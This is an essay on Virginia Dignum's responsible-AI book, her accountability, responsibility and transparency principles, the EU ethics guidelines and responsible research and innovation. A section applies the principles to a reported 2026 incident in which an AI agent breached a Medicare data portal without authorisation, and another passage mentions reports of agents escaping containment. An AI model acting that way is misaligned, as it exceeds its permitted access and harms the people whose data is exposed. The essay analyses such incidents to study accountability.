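# Virginia Dignum's "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" and its relation to responsible research and innovation

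## Dignum's 2019 book and her work in the EU expert group

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum uses "responsible AI" to mean human responsibility for developing and using artificial intelligence in line with human values. She set out the idea in her 2019 book, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Her central claim is that an AI system can never answer for what it does, so the people and organisations around it must. To help them, she proposed the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). European research policy already had a related idea, responsible research and innovation (RRI), in which researchers, companies and the public together steer innovation towards socially desirable ends. The European Commission had also asked a group of outside experts, including Dignum, to write ethics guidelines for AI. Critics of such efforts argue that companies will change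 their conduct only under legally enforceable rules.

Dignum came to ethics from engineering. Before her doctorate she worked for 12 years in consultancy and system development, mostly on knowledge management and on expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Virginia Dignum*, she took her PhD at Utrecht in 2004 with a thesis on "organizational interaction". At Delft University of Technology she then did research on AI and values and on multi-agent systems, in which many programs, sometimes alongside people, pursue their own goals and have to coordinate. Her first book was an edited handbook on organisational models for such systems. This background probably influenced her 2019 book, in which she locates responsibility in the roles people hold and the links between them.

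By then she had moved to a professorship at Umeå University in Sweden, where she leads a research group on social and ethical AI. She also founded ALLAI, a Dutch alliance on AI, with Catelijne Muller and Aimee van Wynsberghe. In *Book Review*, published in the journal *Prometheus*, Yorke-Smith (2020) counts her among the leading figures of the European movement for responsible AI. He broadly contrasts that movement with a Chinese emphasis on AI for government control and an American emphasis on commercial gain.

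### The book

Dignum wrote *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for undergraduates and for readers without a technical background. Her preface is dated May 2019, and Springer published the book that November. It is short, at 127 numbered pages. She says at the start that her subject is the present, and that she will offer neither scenarios of doom nor "visions of heaven on earth".

Dignum defines AI as artefacts that perceive their environment and take the actions that maximise their chance of success at some goal. Her account of responsibility depends on the word "artefact", which means a tool that somebody built for a purpose. In her view, a tool cannot be a responsible actor, so responsibility for an AI system's behaviour must lie with people and organisations, even where the designers could not have foreseen that behaviour. She concludes that society needs a chain of responsibility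 that connects the system's behaviour to those who must answer for it.

For the same reason, she rejects proposals, notably from the European Parliament, to give AI systems some kind of legal personhood. She writes that these proposals are based more on science fiction than on science, and that they are legally unnecessary because the companies and people on whose behalf the systems operate already have legal personhood.

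The argument is brief and rules out the machine as a bearer of responsibility more or less by definition, so the introduction offers little to persuade a reader who suspects that a sufficiently capable system might one day count as an actor. It also does not settle which humans should answer. Dignum considers a parole decision, a medical diagnosis and a refused mortgage, each resting on an AI system's output, and lists the candidates: the developer of the algorithm, the providers of the data, the manufacturers of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the use, and the user who accepted the result. She concedes that dividing responsibility among them is not simple.

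The list is so long because the results of an AI system depend on choices that people make around the algorithm. An algorithm is like a recipe for apple pie. Someone has to bake the pie, and the result depends just as much on the apples and the baker as on the recipe. With an AI system, people choose whether to collect data that suit the domain or download a free set from the internet, whether to build a diverse team or hire the cheapest one, how to test the system and where to deploy it. Dignum therefore analyses the whole socio-technical system, which is the program together with the people, organisations and rules around it. She adds that responsible AI requires participation, by which she means that everyone should have access to information and education about AI, and that developers need training in its social, ethical and legal effects.

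The seven chapters build up to this position and then try to make it practical. After the introduction, the second chapter explains what AI is under the headings of autonomy, adaptability and interaction. The third covers the main ethical theories and the role of values, and includes the familiar trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several).

The fourth chapter, "Taking Responsibility", is the core of the book. Dignum opens it with a few pages on RRI, spends about ten on the ART principles and closes with Design for Values, a method for turning abstract values into concrete norms, and those norms into requirements that people can check. In the fifth chapter, she asks whether AI systems could themselves reason ethically and what moral status they have. She argues that no artefact, however advanced, can have the moral standing of a human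 being. The sixth chapter covers governance, codes of conduct, inclusion and the way people talk about AI. The last covers jobs, education, risks to society and, in about three pages, superintelligence.

In slides from the same year, Dignum (2019) gave a scheme that fits the three middle chapters well. Responsibility *in* design means making sure that the development process takes account of ethical and social effects. Responsibility *by* design means building ethical reasoning into the system. Responsibility *for* designers concerns the integrity of researchers and companies, and the regulation and certification that keep them to it.

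Dignum defines responsible AI in several ways. In the introduction she writes that it is about "being responsible for the power that AI brings". Yorke-Smith collected several more definitions from later pages. In one, responsible AI is the development of intelligent systems according to fundamental human principles and values. In another, it is perhaps best seen as a code of behaviour, for AI systems but above all "for us". Her closing definition focuses on human responsibility and adds a purpose, human flourishing in a sustainable world. The main point in all of them is that the responsibility is human, but they differ on whether the term also covers the system's own conduct. Dignum writes at one point that responsible AI is about "our own role" and not about the characteristics of AI systems, yet she devotes a chapter to ethical reasoning by machines.

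She also concedes that other people use the label for quite different things. It can refer to:

- policies for governing research and development and the use of AI in society;
- the role of developers, individually and as a group;
- inclusion, diversity and universal access;
- predictions and reflections about the benefits and risks of AI.

That candid admission matters for anyone who reads a company's or a government's commitment to "responsible AI", because two organisations can make the same commitment and promise different things.

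Dignum also distinguishes responsible AI from AI ethics. She defines ethics as the study of morals and values, and responsibility as the practical application of ethical, legal, economic and cultural concerns to decide what benefits society as a whole. In her view, responsible AI requires action, while ethics requires only observation. This distinction explains the book's practical focus, but it depends on a narrow idea of ethics. Applied ethics has always been about what to do, and the expert group she sat on used the word "ethics" for guidelines that it wanted engineers to act on. Her distinction is best read as a warning against stopping at principles. She repeats the warning when discussing governance, writing that lists of principles are not enough and naming regulation, certification and codes of conduct as possible mechanisms for action.

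Yorke-Smith's main doubt was whether the book gets beyond principles. He called it a valuable contribution and its author well qualified, and recommended it to anyone who wants to know how to build responsible AI from values "in the European fashion". But he asked who would disagree with its central point, that people should design, develop and deploy AI responsibly. He found no details of how readers should act in practice. He thought it unfair to expect them from a book about principles, though case studies would have helped. He also wondered how many of the researchers, developers and users Dignum addresses would read a high-level academic book, or recognise their own share of the responsibility in it.

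That last question is about more than sales. Dignum's preface ends by saying that "we are all responsible for Responsible AI", and a duty that falls on everybody is easy for each person to leave to the others. Her remedy is the chain of responsibility, and a worked case could have tested it. Yorke-Smith was writing from Delft, Dignum's former university, so his review was hardly hostile. Another reviewer, Nicolas Gold, was even warmer, and in an extract on Springer's page for the book he recommends it to policymakers too.

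### The expert group and its guidelines

Dignum wrote her preface a month after the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its guidelines. The European Commission had set up the group to advise it on its new AI strategy. The Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, describes three tasks for the members: recommending policy on the mid- and long-term challenges of AI, helping the Commission reach a wider public through an online forum called the European AI Alliance, and proposing ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. The work was unpaid, and its results would not bind the Commission.

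The call was for up to 30 members. In June the Commission chose 52 from nearly 500 applications (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). They came from universities, business and civil society. The members included Dignum and van Wynsberghe, who both then worked in Delft's technology and policy faculty (TU Delft, *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group*, 2018).

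The fullest account of how the group worked comes from its coordinator at the Commission, the lawyer Nathalie Smuha, who was naturally inclined to defend it. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) reports that the members represented 28 countries and that 44% were women. Interests were less evenly represented. Membership changed over time. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a parliamentary question, Breton (2022) put the final count at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He explained that the Commission had needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors.

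Smuha responds to the concern about industry's influence by arguing that the group adopted its texts by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views, and that members did not split by employer on the most disputed points. Both may be true, but a consensus rule also lets a bloc keep out a sentence it dislikes, at least until someone calls a vote. This is relevant to the later dispute over whether the guidelines should have named prohibited uses.

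The High-Level Expert Group on AI had only six months from its first meeting to produce a draft and three more to revise it. *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, from accountability to transparency. Trustworthy AI, the group's name for its goal, had two components: an "ethical purpose", which included respect for the law, and technical robustness. The draft stated that the guidelines were not legally binding and were no substitute for regulation.

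The group received more than 500 comments during a six-week public consultation. Some commenters objected that the draft did not separate ethics from law, so the group split the first component, and Trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. Others asked what to do when requirements conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs, with the condition that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form. It also widened the scope from AI "made in Europe" to all AI used there.

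Some disagreements could not be resolved this way. Smuha recalls that the members argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether the risks worth naming included artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) and machines that make their own moral judgments.

The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It starts from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Beneficence", the duty to do good, had stood among five principles in the draft and was another of the contested points. From the four principles the members derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) explains roughly as follows:

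1. **Human agency and oversight.** AI should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to oversee it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** Systems should be secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Organisations should protect personal data, look after the quality of their data and control access to them.
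4. **Transparency.** It should be possible to trace and explain a system's decisions, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to all and involve those whom the systems affect.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** AI should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and be sustainable.
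7. **Accountability.** Auditors should be able to assess algorithms, data and design processes, and people should have access to redress.

The expert group's seven requirements include two of Dignum's three ART principles, transparency and accountability, by name. The third, responsibility, falls under accountability, where the group calls for mechanisms to ensure "responsibility and accountability" for AI systems and their outcomes. Most of the requirements describe what a system, or the organisation running it, should be like, whereas Dignum starts with who must answer for the system.

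The overlap does not prove her influence, since accountability and transparency were common themes in 2019 and the expert group wrote the guidelines collectively. Little is recorded about Dignum's own part in them. ALLAI's press release *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* names ALLAI's three founders, including Dignum, as contributors and quotes her praising the "concrete practical handles" that the guidelines give to organisations, policymakers and the public. Other members had specific jobs. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) lists Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led a trade association for technology companies, as co-rapporteur for the assessment list, a set of questions that organisations could use to check their systems against the seven requirements.

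Dignum and every other member signed the final document, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. However, according to a notice on the first page, members did not necessarily agree with every statement. Smuha explains that the consensus covered the document as a whole.

One passage, however, is very close to Dignum's thinking. Critics of the draft had pointed out that trust is a relation between people, so it makes no sense to trust a machine. The group replied in the final version that trustworthiness concerns all the actors and processes in a system's socio-technical context, as well as the system itself. In her preface a month later, Dignum wrote much the same about responsibility, which she placed with the socio-technical system around the applications rather than the applications themselves. The similarity shows that she could sincerely endorse the passage, but not that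 she wrote it.

In June 2019, the group published 33 policy and investment recommendations, including that European institutions and governments consider binding rules for AI systems that can significantly affect human lives. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, and it ended in July 2020. That month, the group presented a revised assessment list, a checklist with which developers and deployers could assess themselves. It based the revisions on feedback from organisations that had tried the first version.

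## Accountability, responsibility and transparency as design principles

Dignum proposed the ART principles in a 2017 conference paper, before she wrote the book. The following March, she explained them to a wider audience in Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018), a short article on a university blog. There she calls them three pillars "of equal importance".

Accountability, in that article, means explaining and justifying decisions and actions to users and anyone else with whom the system interacts. For example, a bank that turns down a mortgage application must tell the applicant why. Dignum requires these reasons to come from the decision-making algorithm itself rather than from a justification written afterwards, so the system needs some representation of the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates.

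The principle of responsibility concerns people. The more parties contribute to a system, the harder it becomes to trace a decision back to the data behind it and to whoever chose, built or approved each part. The chain of responsibility is meant to keep decisions traceable. In her 2019 slides, Dignum also puts liability under this principle, along with the risks of robots and chatbots that people may mistake for humans.

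Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms a system uses to make decisions and learn. The same need applies to the data, including where they came from, who manages them and how they change.

The example of a refused mortgage shows how transparency, accountability and responsibility differ. A bank that publishes its code and training data is transparent, but the applicant may still have no reasons she can understand. If the bank gives her reasons, it is accountable in Dignum's sense, but outsiders can check those reasons only if the system is open to inspection. Even then, she may not know whether the bank, the software supplier or the seller of the data is responsible for correcting a mistake. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a company study based on Dignum's principles, treats transparency as what makes it possible to assess accountability and responsibility.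 It also divides transparency into understanding how the system works and knowing who decided what during development. Knowing who decided what probably matters more for the chain of responsibility.

Calling the pillars equal does not help when they conflict with other goals. In her slides, Dignum asks whether to prefer a 95% accurate system without explanations or an 80% accurate system with them. She lists the question under responsibility, which suggests that no formula can answer it and that an identifiable person has to make the choice and defend it.

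Dignum's early definition of responsibility was flawed because it covered both the role of people and the "capability of AI systems to answer for" decisions. That definition appears in the Delft article, whereas she states in the book that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system". Both ideas appear in *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an article by Dignum that the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, republished before a summit in May 2018. She asks for AI systems that can answer for their decisions, and a few paragraphs later writes that a self-driving car is not accountable because it is an artefact. The Delft article had listed the car among the parties that might be to blame for an accident. In a 2017 journal paper, Dignum had gone further and written that no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility, although she concluded that AI systems are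 tools under the full control and responsibility of their owners or users.

She probably meant "answer for" only in the sense that the system should supply the records and reasons a person needs in order to answer. On that reading there is no contradiction. The phrase was still unfortunate, because it would help a company that wanted to blame its software. By 2022 Dignum had removed the ambiguity. She wrote that responsible AI demands more of people and organisations rather than transferring their responsibility to machines. They must answer for what the application does and for their own decision to use AI in that setting.

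### The artefact argument

Dignum's case for placing responsibility with people and organisations rests on three steps:

1. AI systems are artefacts.
2. An artefact cannot be a responsible actor.
3. Somebody must be responsible for what an AI system does.

Dignum does not state step 3, but without it she could conclude only that the machine is not responsible, and not that people are.

Step 1 is hard to deny, and Dignum still holds it. In a 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, she said that AI, unlike the weather, is "an artifact of technology that people build", so people have options, including not building it. In 2019 she used this premise to say who must answer when things go wrong, but she now uses it mainly against the idea that AI is inevitable, which she thinks suits the small group of people making the decisions. The interviewer raised what Dignum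 has called the "anthropomorphization error", the habit of treating AI itself as the danger when the danger lies in human choices. The premise still applies to systems that carry out long tasks on their own, since people build those too.

Step 2 is weaker, because the fact that somebody built a thing does not settle what it can do. Dignum's best support for this step comes later in the book, in a passage that Yorke-Smith quotes: no artefact, however sophisticated, deserves to be called "autonomous" in the original philosophical sense, which is roughly that of setting one's own ends. This gives a reason for the step and fits today's systems reasonably well, but a claim about every possible artefact needs further argument. Companies are a difficult case, since people create them for a purpose, yet Dignum counts organisations among the responsible actors. She could reply, correctly, that a company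 decides through human beings who can deliberate and feel the force of a reproach. But that reply makes responsibility depend on the capacity to deliberate rather than on whether something was built.

The best-known objection is to step 3. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning after deployment changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. When it does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Robert Sparrow later made a similar case about autonomous weapons. If they are right, Dignum can establish that the machine is not responsible and still be unable to identify a person who is.

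In the book she answers only that chains of responsibility are needed even then, which restates the demand. Her 2022 formulation is a better reply because it makes people answerable for the decision to use the system. A company that releases a product knowing that it cannot predict the product's behaviour still controls the release and knows the risk, so it has the control and knowledge that Matthias found missing. The law has long treated dangerous animals and defective products this way, and an owner or manufacturer may have to pay without having foreseen the particular injury.

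The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, in which one party has a duty to another to see that something happens, from backward-looking responsibility, in which it is fitting to hold someone responsible for what has happened. Matthias's gap is a problem for the backward-looking kind, above all for blame. Dignum's chain is mostly forward-looking. It assigns the tasks of testing, monitoring, correcting and compensating, and can do so before anyone knows what will go wrong. There will probably still be cases in which somebody was hurt although everyone took reasonable care, and blaming any individual would be unjust. Dignum can accept this, since she writes in her preface that learning from failures matters more than assigning blame for them, but her chain then establishes less responsibility than the phrase "we are responsible" seems to imply.

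Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, agrees with Dignum that only humans can be responsible agents, but finds responsibility hard to attribute in practice. Many hands contribute to an AI system over a long time, as do what he calls "many things", meaning the other technologies involved. He concludes that those who use AI owe an explanation to the people its decisions affect. This is close to Dignum's accountability, but it starts from the person affected.

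### Legal personhood

If no human can fairly be held responsible, one option is to make the machine legally responsible. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Dignum objects that people and companies can already be held legally responsible. This objection does not depend on the argument that machines are artefacts, which would be a weak case against electronic personhood because legal persons, such as shipping companies, have never needed a mind or a conscience.

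A Canadian case supports her. In a dispute over what its website's chatbot had told a customer, Air Canada argued that the bot was a separate legal entity, and lost. The University of Edinburgh's *The ART Principles*, a set of course slides, uses the case to teach responsibility, because the airline had to answer for the chatbot's statements just as it would for an ordinary web page. Since the company was identifiable and able to pay, treating the chatbot as a legal person would only have let the company avoid liability.

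The case for personhood is stronger where no such company exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an economy in which many AI systems act with no responsible entity behind them, some so embedded in payment systems or supply chains that they resemble banks that are too big to fail. Searching for a human owner might then be futile. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written after reports of AI agents that escaped containment and gained unauthorised access, starts from a view closer to Dignum's, treating automated technology as a proxy for human intent. But it accepts that the law could extend responsibility to agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical.

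Both works identify a real gap in the chain of responsibility, but it is less clear that legal personhood would close it. A legal person without assets cannot compensate anybody, so someone would have to fund it. The law could require that funder to register as the owner, which is Dignum's solution again. However, her claim that existing legal persons are "sufficient" assumes that one of them can always be held to account.

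### From a value to a requirement

Dignum presents ART as an application of Design for Values, which she describes as having three activities. Developers identify the values at stake and whose they are. They decide whether moral questions will be settled by an algorithm, the user or regulation. Then they link each value to formal requirements that the system must meet.

The last activity is the hardest, and her group at Umeå proposed a way of doing it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, including Dignum, 2019) accepts that many systems will stay opaque because the model is too complex or the code is a trade secret. It therefore proposes putting a "glass box" around the system, which is a set of explicit limits on its inputs and outputs. Aler Tubella and Dignum (2019) presented the idea in *The Glass Box Approach* at an AI safety workshop that August.

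The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, developers and stakeholders translate a value into norms using statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a mortgage system, they might agree that, from the customer's point of view, revealing only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting privacy. They then turn the norm into a requirement on inputs or outputs, in this case that nobody may feed the system any other personal data. Every requirement stays linked to the norm and value it serves, so anyone can later find out why it exists.

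In the observation stage, people or programs check the requirements by formal proof, simulation or monitoring, without opening the system. This works only if a machine can verify the norm efficiently. One of the paper's norms, that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the applicant's expected income, is easy to check. Another, that similar customers should get similar decisions, requires data about many applicants and a definition of "similar". The paper gives one possible definition, in which customers are in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other and loans within $5,000, and points out how much bias such a definition can introduce. If the bank considers expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

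The limits set for an AI system can also be poorly chosen. For example, a rule that caps mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary years but fails when that rate falls to zero, because the cap is then zero too.

An invented example shows how much depends on the interpretation stage. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 mortgage applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay the loan; in group B, 450 would. The bank's system approves 600 applicants from A and 420 from B. Is the system fair?

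| Norm | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | Fails by 18 points |
| Equal approval of those who would repay | 540 of 600 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) | Met |
| Equal approval of those who would not repay | 60 of 400 (15%) | 15 of 550 (2.7%) | Fails by about 12 points |

The same decisions can be judged fair or unfair depending on the norm a regulator applies. The system fails if fairness means equal approval rates across groups, but passes if it means that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. It fails again under equal odds, a stricter norm used by machine-learning researchers, which requires equal approval rates both among those who would repay and among those who would not.

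The bank also cannot satisfy everybody. If it raised approvals in group B to 600, at least 150 of those loans would go to people who could not repay them, and some would lose their homes. If it cut approvals in group A to 420, it could serve at most 70% of the good borrowers there, against 90% in B. Someone has to decide which of these outcomes is acceptable, and Dignum argues that they should decide openly. In *The AI agenda*, an interview with the Swedish research institute RISE, she doubts that anyone can guarantee a system free of conflict with human values, because people interpret and rank values differently. She asks instead for openness about which reading of fairness a system uses and why. This is a modest demand but a useful one, because a bank that must publish its norm can no longer say only that its system is "fair".

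The bank in the example can check approval rates on the day of the decision, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate the other two rows. A method that requires norms a machine can easily verify will tend to favour the norm that is easiest to count, whether or not it is the best account of fairness. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) makes the related criticism that the Glass Box, by concentrating on measurable requirements, is limited to technical compliance, while AI is a socio-technical system. This seems slightly unfair as a description of the interpretation stage, which is supposed to involve all the stakeholders, but it seems right about what happens afterwards.

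The Glass Box is also in tension with the principles it serves. In 2018 Dignum wanted reasons that came from the algorithm itself, but a year later her group accepted that the algorithm might remain opaque. If a bank refuses an applicant, the Glass Box can show her that the bank stayed within its limits, but if those limits left the bank free to refuse her, she still does not know why it did.

### The Medicare breach

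An agent that acts where no one has authorised it is a harder test of these principles than a mortgage system, which makes one kind of decision for an organisation that chose to use it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

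Accountability would require OpenAI to explain and justify its agent's actions to the Australian government and anyone whose records were at risk. None of them had chosen to use the system, but Dignum's definition just about covers them with the phrase "others with whom the system interacts". The agent's own explanation would not be enough, because OpenAI would also have to justify the decision to let it operate with that much freedom.

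The principle of responsibility requires working out who belongs in the chain. The candidates are the people who trained the agent, those who set its task and gave it network access, those who were supposed to be watching it, and perhaps those who secured the portal. Possibly none of them foresaw the breach, which is the situation Matthias describes. The reply to him is fairly convincing here, because releasing an agent that can act on other people's systems is a decision with a known kind of risk. The portal's operator may also have made mistakes, but that would not cancel the responsibility of those who ran the agent.

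Transparency requires records good enough for an outsider to reconstruct what the agent did and which data it reached. The principles also help to separate two possible explanations for the delay. Either OpenAI did not know about the breach for much of the summer, which would mean its monitoring was inadequate, or it knew and failed on accountability. But the principles do not include a deadline, a duty to report or an authority to report to, so a company could keep silent for three months and still say that it was preparing its explanation.

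### Who hears the account

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens (2007). *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists its elements: an actor, a forum, a relationship between them, an account and consequences. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Dignum's 2018 definition includes an actor and an account but no such forum, because its audience of users and partners cannot compel an answer or reject a bad one.

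Dignum's ITU article associates accountability with liability, and her slides put mechanisms for settling conflicts under responsibility. *Governance by Glass-Box* ends by comparing technical tools without legal backing to privately owned militias, which lack effective accountability, and calls for standards and legislation. *Contestable Black Boxes*, a paper from her group (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), takes the citizen's perspective. It observes that European data protection law includes a right to contest automated decisions, and that AI researchers have paid this right much less attention than the right to an explanation.

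Others have included the forum in their requirements from the start. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) presents Dignum's principles alongside those of the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, whose conditions for trusting an autonomous system include a social framework for recourse as well as explanation and verification. The Edinburgh slides teach the "A" in ART using Bovens's actor and forum, including consequences, which corrects the definition without saying so.

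The repair matters to the mortgage applicant. If the bank tells her, truthfully and in plain language, that it refused her because its system expects her income to fall, she has an explanation. But when the prediction is wrong, she also needs someone who can hear both sides, overturn the refusal and make the bank compensate her for losing the house in the meantime.

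## Responsible research and innovation compared with Dignum's principles

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is meant to give people a say while researchers and companies are still deciding what to make, whereas courts and inspectorates usually hear complaints about an AI system after it has harmed somebody. The idea is older than Dignum's principles and did not begin with AI.

In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston trace the idea back to around 1970, when scientists in Britain and the United States founded societies for social responsibility in science. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for their own genetic modification experiments. In 2002, Guston proposed that universities set up "centers for responsible innovation", partly to counter commercial pressure on research. Much of the early practice came from nanotechnology,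 where an American government programme brought social scientists into the research itself.

More practically, European officials also wanted to avoid another costly surprise like the public's rejection of genetically modified crops. Then a Dutch plan to install smart electricity meters collapsed over privacy concerns that its planners had recognised too late. RRI was therefore, from the start, partly a way to protect public investment in technology, which gives some reason to suspect that its purpose is to win acceptance for decisions already made.

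### Three versions of RRI

René von Schomberg, who worked on research policy at the European Commission, wrote the most cited definition of RRI. He defines it as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive", with the aim of making both the process and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg and Hankins, in *Introduction to the International Handbook on Responsible Innovation* (2019), explain that "mutually responsive" rests on an ethics of co-responsibility, in which innovators have to listen and the other parties also commit themselves to shared goals. Von Schomberg took those goals from the values behind European Union policy, including fundamental rights, sustainable development and a competitive market economy. These can conflict, and the definition does not rank them.

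Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave a more practical version in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They describe four capacities, or dimensions:

- **Anticipation** means thinking through what a technology might do before it is in wide use. The Dutch planners could have asked, before ordering any meters, what frequent readings would reveal about when a family is at home.
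- **Reflexivity** means that researchers examine their own assumptions and how they have framed the problem. The biologists at Asilomar treated genetic modification as a matter of health and safety, and later critics complained that they had left out its political and economic side, such as who would profit.
- **Inclusion** means bringing in people from outside the laboratory or company. One method is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible research and innovation* lists among the methods it pioneered. A panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes its own recommendations.
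- **Responsiveness** means changing course because of what the other three activities have brought to light.

Responsiveness is the hardest of the four dimensions to achieve, and the 2013 paper gives a good example of it. British researchers studying ways to cool the planet planned to pump water up a kilometre-long hose to a balloon, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The research council that funded them made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel. The panel wanted more work first, including on what the public thought, and the council postponed the test. The researchers later cancelled it, partly because a patent application raised a conflict of interest. The council went on to adopt a version of the four dimensions under the name AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

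The European Commission's own version was a list of policy "keys" for Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020. The keys were public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. They are much easier to administer than the four dimensions, since an official can count the women on a team or check whether its papers are free to read. But a project could do well on every key without its members reconsidering what the research was for.

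### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipation is a response to a problem that the British writer David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it cheaply but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, while a smart meter is still a design on paper, it could take an engineer an afternoon to change how often it sends readings. Once millions of homes have meters and suppliers have built their billing around them, the same change may take years.

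Anticipation addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by reducing ignorance while a technology is still easy to change. It can only partly succeed, because nobody can foresee every use of a new technology. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, so that mistakes would do less harm when they were discovered.

Dignum's ART principles help mainly with the second half of the dilemma. Records of how a system works make it easier to notice a bad effect, and a chain of responsibility identifies who has to correct it. This suggests that RRI and ART complement each other more than they compete.

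### What Dignum shares with RRI

Dignum knew the field before she wrote her 2019 book, having co-written a chapter on water governance for Asveld and colleagues' research collection *Responsible Innovation 3* (2017). Her book covers RRI directly before ART, which presents RRI as background to her own principles but does not establish that she derived them from RRI.

The preface offers better evidence that Dignum shares the outlook of RRI. She quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that "we" had better be sure of the purpose we put into a machine, and asks who "we" are. Her answer includes everyone whom AI affects, directly or indirectly. She argues that they all have a right and a duty to help discuss its purpose, because AI is too important "to be left to the technocrats alone". But the participation she asks for in the introduction consists mainly of information, education and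 training. People need these to take part, but they do not guarantee any influence on decisions.

The two approaches differ more clearly in what they ask people to do:

| | RRI | Dignum's ART |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A research programme or innovation, including its purpose | An AI system, with the people and organisations around it |
| Who takes part | Researchers, companies, funders, civil society and the public | Mainly developers, owners and users, who consult other stakeholders about values |
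| At what stage | From the choice of research problem onwards | All stages of development, then use |
| What they must produce | Deliberation that can change the direction of the work | Reasons for decisions, records of data and design choices, and people who answer for the result |
| Who can stop the work | A funder, if it has made payment conditional | The developer or the organisation using the system |

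Suppose the Dutch meters had used AI to predict each household's consumption, and the electricity company had followed ART. It could have explained every prediction, published where the data came from and named the manager responsible for mistakes. A customer might still have objected that the company should not be collecting such detailed data. RRI would have obliged someone to put that question to the public before the meters were installed, but ART's three principles would not have. But a customer who received an absurd bill in 2015 would need an explanation and someone to correct the bill, and a citizens' panel's approval of the meters in 2010 would be of little use to her.

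In some places, the table overstates the contrast. *Designing for Accountable Agents* quotes Dignum's early definition of responsibility, under which developers must integrate societal, legal and moral values "at all stages of development". By 2022, Dignum also wanted developers to document how they had identified the values at stake and who had decided whom to involve. This is useful because an organisation can easily consult only the people who are likely to agree with it. Her Design for Values method is also related to some work on responsible innovation. It draws partly on value sensitive design, which has long been a topic in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*.

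### Question zero

The gap narrowed further when Dignum added what she calls "question zero". It is a section heading in the 2022 paper that made people answerable for choosing to use AI. In *AI*, the slides for a later lecture, Dignum (2025) spells the question out as "Should this AI system be built at all?" and tells her audience to ask why before asking how. She wants those who ask it to weigh benefits to society against possible harms, look beyond what is technically feasible and profitable, and make sure that marginalised people have a voice in the answer. This covers much of anticipation and inclusion.

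The 2022 paper also contains an argument about reflexivity, although Dignum does not use that word. She observes that people increasingly choose which social problems to tackle with AI according to the data available, so a problem without data seems not to exist. A city with excellent records of parking offences and poor records of damp housing, for example, will find it easier to commission a system for parking, and making that system transparent and accountable would do nothing about the damp. Whoever decides which data to collect therefore helps decide which problems get attention.

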